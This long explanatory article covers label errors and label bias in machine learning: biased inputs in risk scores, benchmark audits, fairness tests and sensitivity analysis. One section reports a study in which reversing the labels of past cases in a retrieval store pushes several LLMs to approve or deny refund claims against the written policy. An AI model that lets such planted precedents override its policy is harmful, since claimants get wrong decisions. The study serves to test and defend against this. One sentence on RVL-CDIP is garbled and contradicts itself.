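Whether a model picks up a pattern of errors also depends on the model. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study this for linear models that learn from weaker ones. The learner inherits the errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of labels both have an average squared error of 5, but the learner ends up with an error of 3 when trained on one set and 6 when trained on the other. A model with no information about where people live can't directly learn that the police in one city make fewer arrests, so giving it that information may do harm.

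### How an extra input can make a model worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, assuming that useful inputs help and useless ones do no harm. That is sound when label errors are random. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* proves that if the label is the target plus noise unrelated to the inputs, an extra input can't make an ideally fitted model's predictions of the target worse. When the label is biased, an extra input can make those predictions worse even while it improves predictions of the label.

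Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit, that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other, because heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same number of crimes. They will probably commit fewer in future too, but the police are still more likely to arrest them again. A model that predicts arrests and knows the neighbourhood will therefore raise this person's score when it should lower it.

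Leaving out the extra input improves predictions of the target if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is related to the label and the target in opposite directions, or is related to the label but not to the target. This version of the result measures predictions by their average squared error and assumes that the score changes linearly with the extra input.

These conditions are enough for an input to do harm, but it can also do harm without them. Among people who look the same on the other inputs, let $V$ be the average variance of the scores once the model has the extra input, and $C$ the average covariance of those scores with the target. The paper's main theorem then amounts to

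$$\text{error with the input} - \text{error without it} = V - 2C.$$

The input makes predictions of the target worse whenever $C$ is less than half of $V$. In the straight-line case, this happens when the target rises with the input less than half as steeply as the label does. Using neighbourhood as an input can therefore make predictions of crime worse even if neighbourhood has a real connection with crime.

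In the paper's simulation, all quantities have a standard deviation of 1, and policing has a direct effect of 0.4 on arrests. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests among people with the same past arrests is about 0.31, and the covariance between neighbourhood and future crime is about −0.06. By the equation above, including the neighbourhood makes predictions of crime worse if its direct effect on behaviour is below about 0.38, almost as strong as its effect on arrests.

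#### Two tests on real records

The first test uses real arrests but simulated crimes. The researchers took records of 25,918 people arrested for a felony in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those inputs plus whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people really reoffended, so the researchers generated new offences under a range of assumptions. The model without the district predicted crime better if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, while the model with the district did better if they offended sufficiently more. A county can't tell from its arrest data which assumption is right, so this test doesn't settle which model it should use.

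The second test is stronger because the data include a measure of the target. The researchers used the synthetic copy of the records behind the 2019 study of health-care costs and trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other had 128, all about current health. Whatever the size of the care programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital with only cost as a label could therefore have chosen patients better by removing 22 inputs from its model.

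Chronic conditions are only a proxy for need, so the true gain may differ. Where the records allow it, changing the label is a better remedy than dropping one biased input, which leaves the others in place. For example, a model without the neighbourhood still relies on past arrests, which also depend on policing. If the target is too expensive to collect for everyone, the paper suggests collecting it for a small sample. Even a sample too small for training may be enough to test which inputs help.

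### Past decisions shown to a language model

Labels can also influence a language model that wasn't trained on them. Systems that decide refunds or insurance claims often retrieve similar past cases and show them to the model beside the written policy. The formula above doesn't cover this situation, because the model sees only a few labels and also has the policy. Ideally, the model would follow the policy and ignore any past decision that contradicts it.

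Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this with refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased public policies. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each request, they wrote near-copies, some with facts that called for approval and others with facts that called for denial. They then showed the model three near-copies at a time and changed either the recorded decisions or the facts.

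In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six tries. When it was shown three weak past claims labelled "deny", such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, it approved the refund in none of the six tries. When the researchers relabelled the same three claims "approve", it approved the refund in all six.

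Across all 65 requests, changing the three labels from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.7 to 49.0. The effect was positive under all nine policies. It was about as large for the requests that further testing showed were not close calls for DeepSeek.

The researchers repeated the test with three Claude and three GPT models. They also used a second set of near-copies, which changed only the facts relevant to the rule that made the request a close call. In the table, the effect of the facts is how much approvals change when unlabelled cases that deserve approval replace unlabelled cases that deserve denial. A dagger marks results whose 95% interval includes zero.

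| Model | Effect of labels, first set | Effect of labels, second set | Effect of facts, first set | Effect of facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1† |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4† | −3.6† | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
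| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8† | +2.3† | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1† | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the labels. Yao and colleagues did not detect this effect in Terra or in the largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol. On the second set, Sol moved slightly away from the labels. An average near zero can hide effects on individual requests. On the second set, for example, "approve" labels raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

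#### Why removing the labels is not enough

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect from the labels. Cases that clearly deserved approval made every model less likely to approve the new request, although for DeepSeek the effect on the second set could be due to chance. When the past cases involved guests who had no hot water or no water at all, DeepSeek treated ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were inferring what the new request lacked or whether strong cases raised the standard for approval.

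As a result, even correctly labelled past cases can make a model approve fewer requests. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests when shown no past cases, but only 40.0% when shown three deserving cases correctly labelled "approve". Removing the labels from those cases lowered the rate further, to 34.6%.

Instructions reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a run on DeepSeek, the effect was 39.0 points without any instruction. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome cut the effect to 21.8 points, while telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions cut it to 29.1. In a separate test on invented policies, letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

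#### Cases chosen by a search

In practice, a search program usually picks the past cases, so they may be less similar to the new request. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect was much smaller, at 6.3 points, and could be due to chance. The researchers then put all 780 near-copies in a store and let a keyword search choose three for each request. Reversing every label in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. With the request's own near-copies removed from the store, the shift was still 15.6 points.

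Reversing the stored labels had no detectable effect on Opus or Sol, but both did worse when shown past cases, even correctly labelled ones. On the requests where three people had read the policies and agreed on an answer, Opus matched that answer 19.7 points less often with correctly labelled cases from the store than with no past cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often.

#### Limits of the experiment

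These effects would probably be smaller on a typical stream of requests. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, and usually gave all three past cases the same label. They wrote the requests and near-copies with an AI assistant, so the store is much tidier than a company's archive and has far more close matches for each new request. The human answers are also a weak standard, because the policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests that the three people judged. The smaller differences between models are uncertain, because the study used only nine policies and three repetitions for each Claude and GPT model.

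The label-swapping test is still good evidence that the labels changed the decisions, because everything else stayed the same. A company can run the same test on its own system by taking some close calls, swapping the labels on the retrieved cases and counting how many decisions change. It should also run the same requests without any retrieved cases, and repeat both tests whenever it changes the model.

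## Scoring a model against labels that contain errors

Test labels usually come from the same source as training labels, so they contain errors at about the same rate. A model loses credit when it answers a mislabelled case correctly and gains credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the label. Its score can therefore be well above or below its true accuracy.

### What a score measures when some labels are wrong

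Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a comment breaks a forum's rules. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $r$ the share of labels that are right. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If they make their mistakes independently,

$$\text{score} = ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

When 90% of the labels are correct ($r=0.90$), a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 90%. A model that copies the labels, errors included, is right 90% of the time but scores 100%.

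Most real models repeat some of the errors but not all. Let $c$ be the share of all cases in which the model repeats a wrong label. The model is right when it matches a right label ($\text{score}-c$ of all cases) and when it differs from a wrong one ($1-r-c$). Adding these and rearranging gives

$$\text{score} = a-(1-r)+2c,$$

which holds for any yes-or-no task, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If nobody knows $c$, the score gives only a range. When 90% of labels are right, a score of 86% could come from a model that repeats every wrong label and is right 76% of the time, or from one that repeats none and is right 96% of the time.

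### Estimating true accuracy from an audit sample

A team can narrow that range by having someone carefully relabel an audit sample without seeing the stored labels or the model's answers. The sample has to include both cases where the model agreed with the stored label and cases where it disagreed. In this example, the model agrees with 9,200 of 10,000 labels.

| | Cases | Model right in the sample | Estimated number right |
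|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the label | 9,200 | 98% | 9,016 |
| Model disagrees with the label | 800 | 45% | 360 |
| All | 10,000 | | 9,376 |

The model scores 92% against the labels, but its actual accuracy is about 93.8%. A team that checked only the cases where the model and the labels disagree, and assumed that the model was right everywhere else, would get 95.6%. Checking only the disagreements can never lower a score, because it finds correct answers that were marked wrong but misses wrong answers that match wrong labels.

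If this is a yes-or-no task, the audit also measures the labels' accuracy. The labels are right in the 9,016 cases where they and the model are both correct, and in the 440 disagreements that the model got wrong. That is 94.6% of all cases, so the labels are slightly more accurate than the model. Both are wrong in 184 cases, but if their errors were independent, we would expect only about 34. A team that knew the labels were 94.6% accurate and used the formula for independent errors would estimate the model's accuracy at 97.1%, which is much too high.

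With 200 cases from each row, the estimate of 93.8% has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the agreements, because there are so many of them. The team should therefore relabel more agreements than disagreements, even though the reviewer will rarely find errors in the agreements.

Results on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs, show how much it matters to check a model's supposed successes as well as its supposed errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored models on it using a later relabelling in which people had marked every noticeable object. When Guo accepted the newly marked objects but kept the original labels as valid answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only the marked objects, and left out images in which people had marked none, its accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%,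 a difference that could be due to chance. In this second comparison, the model gained credit for about a quarter of its supposed errors but lost credit for 13% of its supposed successes.

Many corrections address only acceptable answers that were marked wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) re-judged models' answers to questions about pictures, but only those that the official scoring had rejected. On the ST-VQA benchmark, this raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The increase is good evidence that the official scoring rejects many acceptable answers, but the corrected scores may be too high because they still count any wrong answers that the official scoring accepted.

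### When the auditors make mistakes too

An audit like this treats the careful relabelling as correct, but reviewers make mistakes, and a project may be able to afford an expert for only some of the audited cases. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a method for this situation. A program labels every case, two people label a random subset, and an expert, called the adjudicator, decides a random subset of those. The researchers set in advance each case's chance of being audited, $\pi$, and each audited case's chance of reaching the adjudicator, $\rho$. They can make $\rho$ higher for cases where the two people disagree.

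The method makes two predictions of what the adjudicator would say. The first, $g$, uses the program's score and other facts about the case, and the second, $\mu$, also uses the two people's labels. With $A$ as the adjudicator's actual answer, each case gets the value

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(\mu-g) + \frac{RV}{\pi\rho}(A-\mu),$$

where $R$ is 1 for audited cases, $V$ is 1 for adjudicated ones, and both are otherwise 0. Dividing by the chance of selection makes each selected case stand in for similar ones that nobody checked. If $\pi$ is 10% and $\rho$ is 25%, each adjudicated case represents 40.

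Suppose that, by the first prediction, 30% of a forum's comments are toxic. In the audit, the second prediction is on average 4 percentage points higher than the first. Among the adjudicated comments, the adjudicator's answers are on average 2 points lower than the second prediction. The estimate is then $30+4-2$, or 32%. Values for single comments can be far below 0 or above 1, so only their averages are meaningful.

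Chew and Williams use the method to estimate how common something is and how that varies between groups. The method can also estimate the accuracy of a yes-or-no model, by averaging $\tilde{Y}$ where the model predicts yes and $1-\tilde{Y}$ where it predicts no.

They tested the new method on simulated data with a known truth, running each of three scenarios 1,000 times. When they estimated how the outcome varied with another trait from the program's labels, one person's labels or the two people's combined answer, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Combining the two people's answers didn't help because both tended to be wrong about the same difficult cases. When they estimated how common the outcome was, intervals based on the combined answer contained the true value only 43% to 82% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time for both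 kinds of estimate, as they should. Intervals based on the adjudicated cases alone did too, but the new method's typical error was roughly 10% to 20% smaller when the two people's labels were informative, and no smaller when those labels were poor. The results were similar on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, though the "truth" there came from another panel of crowdworkers.

The method requires the adjudicator to see some cases on which both people agree, because otherwise nobody will find the mistakes they share. It also requires the team to record every case's chance of selection, so the team can't apply it later to cases that someone reviewed because they looked suspicious.

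Even a perfect audit of this kind estimates only what the adjudicator would have said about every case. If the adjudicator decides from police files whether someone reoffended, the audit can correct misread files but can't find crimes the police never recorded. Chew and Williams acknowledge this and show that a biased adjudicator biases the estimates.

### MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark labelled by language models

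Reviewers' mistakes are a particular concern when language models do most of the labelling. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate one of 55 medical scores, such as one for bleeding risk. Its developers used GPT-3.5 to match patients with scores, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and ordinary programs to do the arithmetic. This gave them 11,000 labelled cases, far more than doctors could have labelled at a similar cost.

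Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test cases in three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each label and how it had been derived, five times over. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five checks found a clinically significant error.
2. Gemini then calculated each score afresh, again five times, without seeing the original label. It settled on an answer in 887 cases. In 220 of these the new answer was more than 5% away from the old one, and in 66 the notes didn't allow the score to be calculated at all. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
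3. Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 cases, drawn from those where the old and new labels differed most. Their answers agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

Some errors were obvious. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, and one of the programs counted part of a coma score twice. Others came from unclear questions. Many notes describe weeks of treatment, but the question doesn't specify which day's score to calculate. Official formulas also change, as laws do in legal benchmarks.

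The team picked 50 cases where the original labels looked worst, so the 10 out of 50 doesn't estimate how often those labels are right overall. It does show that the new labels are usually better where the two differ, although 13 of the 50 new labels were still wrong. The same language model carried out the first two phases and may have made the same mistakes twice, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Ye and colleagues estimate that about 19.8% of the original labels are wrong, even if every label that the recalculation didn't flag is right. Having the physicians review a random sample would have given a more reliable estimate.

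#### Training on the original and corrected labels

Developers also use such labels for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that in this case rewards a model for answers that match the label. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and the other with the recalculated ones. On the 887 test cases with new labels, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. An 8.8-point gap could erase or double the differences between the three best published results on the benchmark.

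The experiment shows that changing the labels changed what the model learned. It is weaker evidence that the second copy became better at medicine, because the test labels came from the same Gemini procedure as that copy's training labels. If Gemini misapplies a formula in the same way in both sets, the second copy gets credit for learning the mistake. Grading both copies against physicians' answers would settle this, but 50 cases are too few to measure a nine-point difference reliably.

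### How common label errors are in well-known benchmarks

Human annotators also make many errors. BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow test systems that turn a question in plain English into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults, then had experts check everything it flagged. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider examples with public answers (62.8%). One question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its "correct" query also counts kindergarten. Some of these errors are ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers. But the experts probably missed some errors, because they checked only some of the examples that the agent had passed.

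RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, had a much more thorough audit. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students checked every document over about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 31% of the "letter" labels. The collection's creators had never defined the categories, so the auditors wrote definitions based on what the categories contained. Some of the "letter" labels counted as wrong may therefore reflect where the auditors drew the line between a letter and a memo, which they concede is often unclear.

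The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, but 9.0% of documents have the wrong label, because either another category was right or none was. If the test set has the same error rate, a model with that score must repeat the wrong label on at least 7.8% of test documents. A model that avoids repeating these errors can be correct more often than the labels it is scored against, although Larson and Leach write that it can't, but it can't get a higher score for doing so.

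Models that learn those errors do worse on newer documents. When the researchers retrained seven image models on corrected labels, accuracy rose by at most 4 points on the RVL-CDIP test set but by 10 to 16 points on 1,002 newer pages from other sources. The same group collected those pages and may have labeled them by the same definitions, but that alone would hardly explain such large gains. RVL-CDIP also has codes stamped on its pages that leak the category, much as the text of some court decisions does.

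#### Why difficult benchmarks collect errors

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the cases that models still get wrong. This also selects mislabelled cases, because a model that answers them correctly is scored as wrong. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, of which 11.1% had a wrong label according to the relabelling. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in one group got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. By these figures, the selection kept about a fifth of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

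Relabelling also has errors. An earlier relabelling put ImageNet's overall error rate at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree about whether a label is right for only 86% of images. But both show the same strong concentration of errors. In ImageNet-Hard, which its developers built by this kind of selection, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Checking the selected images by hand can prevent many of these errors. For ImageNet-A, whose developers had people pick out clear pictures of single objects, one annotator found about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

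The same tendency can help to find errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looks for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the questions flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But the method will miss errors that strong models have learned, because those models will agree with the wrong labels. Larson and Leach found that models trained on RVL-CDIP's labels were confident in the wrong ones, so they had people read every document in the dataset.

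### Why a fairness test can pass an unfair model

The calibration test from the health-care study, which compares the outcomes of people with the same score, can give badly wrong results when the label is biased. Suppose a hospital uses high cost as its label for being sick. In one group, 80% of sick people have high costs, but in the other only 50% do, because care is harder to get. Healthy people never have high costs.

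If a model gives some people in both groups a score of 20%, and 20% of them in each group go on to have high costs, the model passes the test on cost. But it is unfair, because $20/0.8$, or 25%, of those people are sick in the first group, compared with $20/0.5$, or 40%, in the second. A fair model that correctly gives a score of 40% to people in both groups who have a 40% chance of being sick fails the test, because 32% of them will have high costs in the first group and 20% in the second.

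Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when this happens, using diagrams of what causes what. If the label is a result of the target, as cost is partly a result of illness, they call it unbiased when a person's group, $A$, reveals nothing more about the label once the target is known:

$$Y \perp A \mid Y^*,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Cost breaks this condition, because equally sick people from different groups cost different amounts. For labels of this kind, the results are:

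| Label | If the model passes the test on the label | If the model fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | It passes on the target too, if the label is informative enough | It fails on the target too |
| Biased | It usually fails on the target | Inconclusive |

A very noisy label can hide a real difference between groups, so a pass on an unbiased label needs the extra condition. Some labels are instead a cause of the target. If such a label is unbiased, a pass carries over to the target without further assumptions, but a failure doesn't.

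Mhasawade and colleagues then re-analysed the synthetic copy of the health-care data. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. It failed the test on cost because White patients cost more than Black patients at the score where doctors start to consider patients for extra care. Adding race as an input made costs equal at that score but widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score. A team that tested only on cost would have considered adding race an improvement.

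The analysis assumes that the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased label for health. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is even larger. More generally, the approach needs at least one unbiased label, and someone who knows the subject has to identify it. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to detect a biased label when no unbiased label is available.

### Whether faulty labels still rank models correctly

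Many researchers accept imperfect labels because they only want to know which model is best. If every model is marked by the same faulty labels, they argue, the best one should still come first. When the errors are independent, this is correct. The formula for a yes-or-no task then becomes

$$\text{score} = (1-r) + (2r-1)a,$$

so a more accurate model gets a higher score whenever more than half of the labels are right. The differences between models shrink, though. With 90% of labels right, a real gap of 5 points appears as 4.

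*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) strengthens this argument by proving that, when labels are costly and may contain errors, the best way to compare the accuracy of two models is to collect one label per case instead of taking a majority vote over several. With a budget of 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 90% of the time, a team could label 3,000 cases once or 1,000 cases three times. Majority votes would be right about 97% of the time and preserve 94% of the accuracy gap between the models, compared with 80% for single labels. But having three times as many cases reduces random variation by a factor of 1.7, which more than makes up for the smaller gap. However, extra cases don't cancel out errors that the models share with the labels.

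The ranking fails when one model repeats more of the wrong labels than another. From the general formula, the less accurate of two models gets the higher score if

$$c_{\text{worse}}-c_{\text{better}} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{better}}-a_{\text{worse}}).$$

A model that is 2 points less accurate than its rival still scores higher if it repeats more wrong labels than the rival does, by over one case in every hundred. Models trained on labels with the same faults as the test labels have the most opportunity to do this, so comparing them with models trained on other data is especially risky. For example, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two general image models never trained on RVL-CDIP, scored only about 55% on its original test set. On the newer pages they scored 92% to 93%, better than every image model trained on RVL-CDIP, even those trained with corrected labels.

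How often rankings change in practice varies a lot. Guo compared 103 models under the original and corrected labels on the part of ImageNet-Hard taken from ImageNet, and about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order. That is reassuring for choosing between a good model and a poor one, but models in the top ten moved by up to two places. Re-judging the rejected answers to questions about pictures changed the ranking of four models on only two benchmarks, and each time two adjacent models swapped places.

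BIRD is the clearest case of a ranking changing when the labels were corrected. Jin and colleagues took 100 random examples, corrected the 48 that contained errors and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order. With so few examples, some of the movement could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain most of it, because the original ranking on these 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. The corrections also rewrote 19 questions, so the systems faced a slightly different test. Some systems had gained credit by making the same mistakes as the annotators. One lost credit on two examples after the corrections because, like the annotators, it had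 not removed duplicates before counting.

A high error rate makes such reversals more likely. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used corrected labels to calculate how models would rank as the share of originally mislabelled cases in a test set grew. The order changed, and powerful models no longer reliably beat simpler ones. Even a low error rate matters when models have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that the leading systems for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses are within a point of each other, so the few percent of labels that are wrong start to decide their order.

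A team choosing between two models can check their ranking by relabelling only a random sample of the cases on which they differ, because cases on which both give the same answer add equally to the accuracy of each. Suppose two yes-or-no models differ on 500 of 10,000 cases, and careful relabelling of 200 of those shows that the first model is right in 120 and the second in 80. The first model is then about 1 percentage point more accurate overall, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

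## Deciding whether the labels are good enough and stating their limits

Careful relabelling can show which of two models agrees more often with the reviewers, but someone has to decide what the reviewers look for. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth depends on such decisions. If they are right, no audit can certify a set of labels as simply correct, and developers have to ask whether the labels are good enough for a particular use.

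### The argument that every ground truth is constructed

The argument has four premises:

1. Making a ground truth requires choices, even when an instrument does the measuring. Someone picks the instrument, the place, the time and the categories.
2. Other choices would have produced different labels for the same task.
3. These choices affect what a model learns and how well it scores.
4. People who reuse a dataset often can't see the choices behind it.

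Högberg and colleagues conclude that labels are reliable only in a particular setting, a property they call "situated reliability". They want dataset makers to report their choices, build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results.

A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars illustrates the first two premises. A crater counted as fresh only if it was missing from an earlier image and present in a later one. A crater that formed last year in a place nobody had photographed would count as "not fresh", however new it looked. The retrained health-care models are good evidence for the third premise, because changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

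Högberg and colleagues also answer four objections. The first is that good datasets simply record natural facts. They reply that anyone who goes through the steps of making one will find points where a different choice would have led to different labels. The second is that an expert is always right, or is as neutral as a sensor. But doctors disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same case. The third is that more data, or more kinds of data, would make the choices irrelevant. They reply that nothing can do this. They assert this more than they argue for it, but someone would have to choose the extra data too. The fourth is that documenting all this takes too much work, and they reply that labels can't be used properly without the documentation.

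These replies show that choices are unavoidable, but not that all labels are equally good. Högberg and colleagues don't claim that they are, and they expect their advice to produce better labels. But they call the process "therefore subjective", which goes too far. The makers of the crater catalogue chose what "fresh" meant, but not whether an earlier image showed a crater. Similarly, when two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is malignant, there is still a right answer and at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason not to treat experts as infallible.

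People can also judge some choices to be worse than others. For example, health-care cost is a worse label for health need than the number of chronic conditions. A dataset that listed a deadly mushroom as edible would be as much a human construction as any other dataset, but people who relied on it could die. The practical question is whether another defensible choice would change the conclusion.

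### Trying more than one set of labels

A sensitivity analysis shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of labels. Developers write down the conclusion they want to draw, make two or more defensible sets of labels, and repeat the training or scoring with each. If the conclusion holds every time, the choice between those sets matters little for it. If it doesn't, they need evidence that favours one set, or they have to report the results from every set.

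#### Fourteen kinds of Martian ground, or five

In *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to classify the ground where a European rover is due to land. They labelled about 1,500 squares of satellite imagery, each 128 metres across, using 14 types of terrain. The network scored 74% on all 14 types and 92% when they merged similar types into five groups.

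Both figures come from one run of the same model and measure intersection over union, averaged over the classes, although Högberg and colleagues describe them as the accuracies of two separately trained models. Intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the label put in the class, divided by the number that either puts there. If ripples cover 100 pixels and the model finds 80 of them but wrongly marks 20 others as ripples, it scores 80/120, or 67%.

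Merging two classes removes any confusion between them, and a model with only one class would always be right, so the higher score doesn't show that the five groups are better labels. Checking which conclusions hold under both sets of labels is more useful than comparing scores. The network was good at finding ripples and boulder fields, which can be dangerous for a rover. It was much less reliable at telling apart similar surfaces within a group, partly because many of them blend into each other, and most of its mistakes were of this kind. Mission planners therefore have to decide whether the rover needs to treat those surfaces differently. If it doesn't, the five groups may be enough.

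A manual check gave similar results. At the sampled locations, the network was right 53% of the time for the exact pixel and 72% for the surrounding landscape as a whole. Merging classes raised the figure to 88%.

#### Mushrooms of unknown edibility

The mushroom dataset doesn't allow this kind of test, because its labeling no longer separates species of unknown edibility from poisonous ones. If it did, a researcher predicting toxicity could leave out the unknown species, or count them as edible, and see how much the results changed. The change could be large, because the 8,124 hypothetical samples in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) come from only 23 species, so one uncertain judgment about a species could affect about 350 labels. UCI Machine Learning Repository's later *Secondary Mushroom Dataset*, which has 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms from 173 species, merges the two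 classes in the same way.

#### Ten ways to label patients in a coma

Sometimes a sensitivity analysis reveals a problem that an ordinary test would miss. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients treated at one US hospital after cardiac arrest. For 1,650 of them, the outcome was unknowable because doctors had withdrawn life support. The researchers labelled these patients in ten ways and trained a model on each version.

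On patients with known outcomes, the ten models had nearly equal AUCs, between 0.921 and 0.927. The researchers then counted how many of the 1,650 patients each model gave at most a 1% chance of recovery, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue life support. Results for six of the ten models appear here.

| How the unknown outcomes were handled | AUC on known outcomes | Patients given at most a 1% chance |
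|---|---|---|
| Assume every withdrawal was correct | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Add only patients for whom three experts all saw almost no chance | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Average three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. Some models predicted better outcomes than others overall, but the models also ranked patients differently. For example, 74 patients were in the bottom third under one model and the top third under another.

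Part of the gap comes from how the researchers turned the experts' ratings into numbers. They used the top of each range, so "very small chance", which meant 1% to 5%, became 5%. If two experts saw no chance and the third chose that rating, the average was 1.7%, which is above the threshold. This conversion can't explain the differences between the methods that didn't use experts, which ranged from 23.4% to 52.0%.

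Some of the ten methods are easier to defend than others. One assumes that every withdrawal was correct, which makes little sense for a tool meant to improve on doctors' decisions. Dropping that method still leaves a range from 0.6% to 43.9%, and no test on these records can narrow that range much. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers predict something else that would help doctors and whose labels they can know.

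#### What the label sets may have in common

A conclusion can hold under every set of labels tried and still be wrong if the sets share a fault. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether an evaluation of a bail tool holds for several outcomes, such as re-arrest and missed court dates, and under different assumptions about how the label relates to the target. Checking only arrests, charges and convictions would be weaker, because all three usually depend on the police finding a suspect. At least one set of labels should come from a different source, such as a survey.

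### What the documentation should record

Later users can repeat these checks only if they know how the labels came about. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, describe how a dataset becomes "naturalized": once enough researchers rely on it, they forget the decisions behind it and treat it as neutral. Högberg and colleagues recommend extending *Datasheets for Datasets*, an existing template for describing a dataset, with questions about the choices its makers could have made differently. For a county's file of re-arrests, an invented example might look like this:

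| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether a released person commits a crime within two years |
| Label and source | Any new arrest in the county's police database |
| Labellers | Arresting officers; an analyst matched arrests to people by name and date of birth |
| Dates | Releases from 2019 to 2022, arrests to the end of 2024, file created in March 2025 |
| Cases without labels | 3,100 people whom judges kept in jail and 240 who left the state |
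| Rejected alternatives | Convictions, because the courts were too slow; a survey, because of its cost |
| Unfit uses | Comparing crime between neighbourhoods; estimating how many people reoffend |

Most of these entries take a few minutes to write while the team still remembers the answers, and some are impossible to reconstruct later. The rejected alternatives are especially useful because the next team can use them to decide which label sets to try. Unfit uses should be described specifically, because a general warning that the data "may contain biases" wouldn't stop anyone from using this file to compare neighbourhoods.

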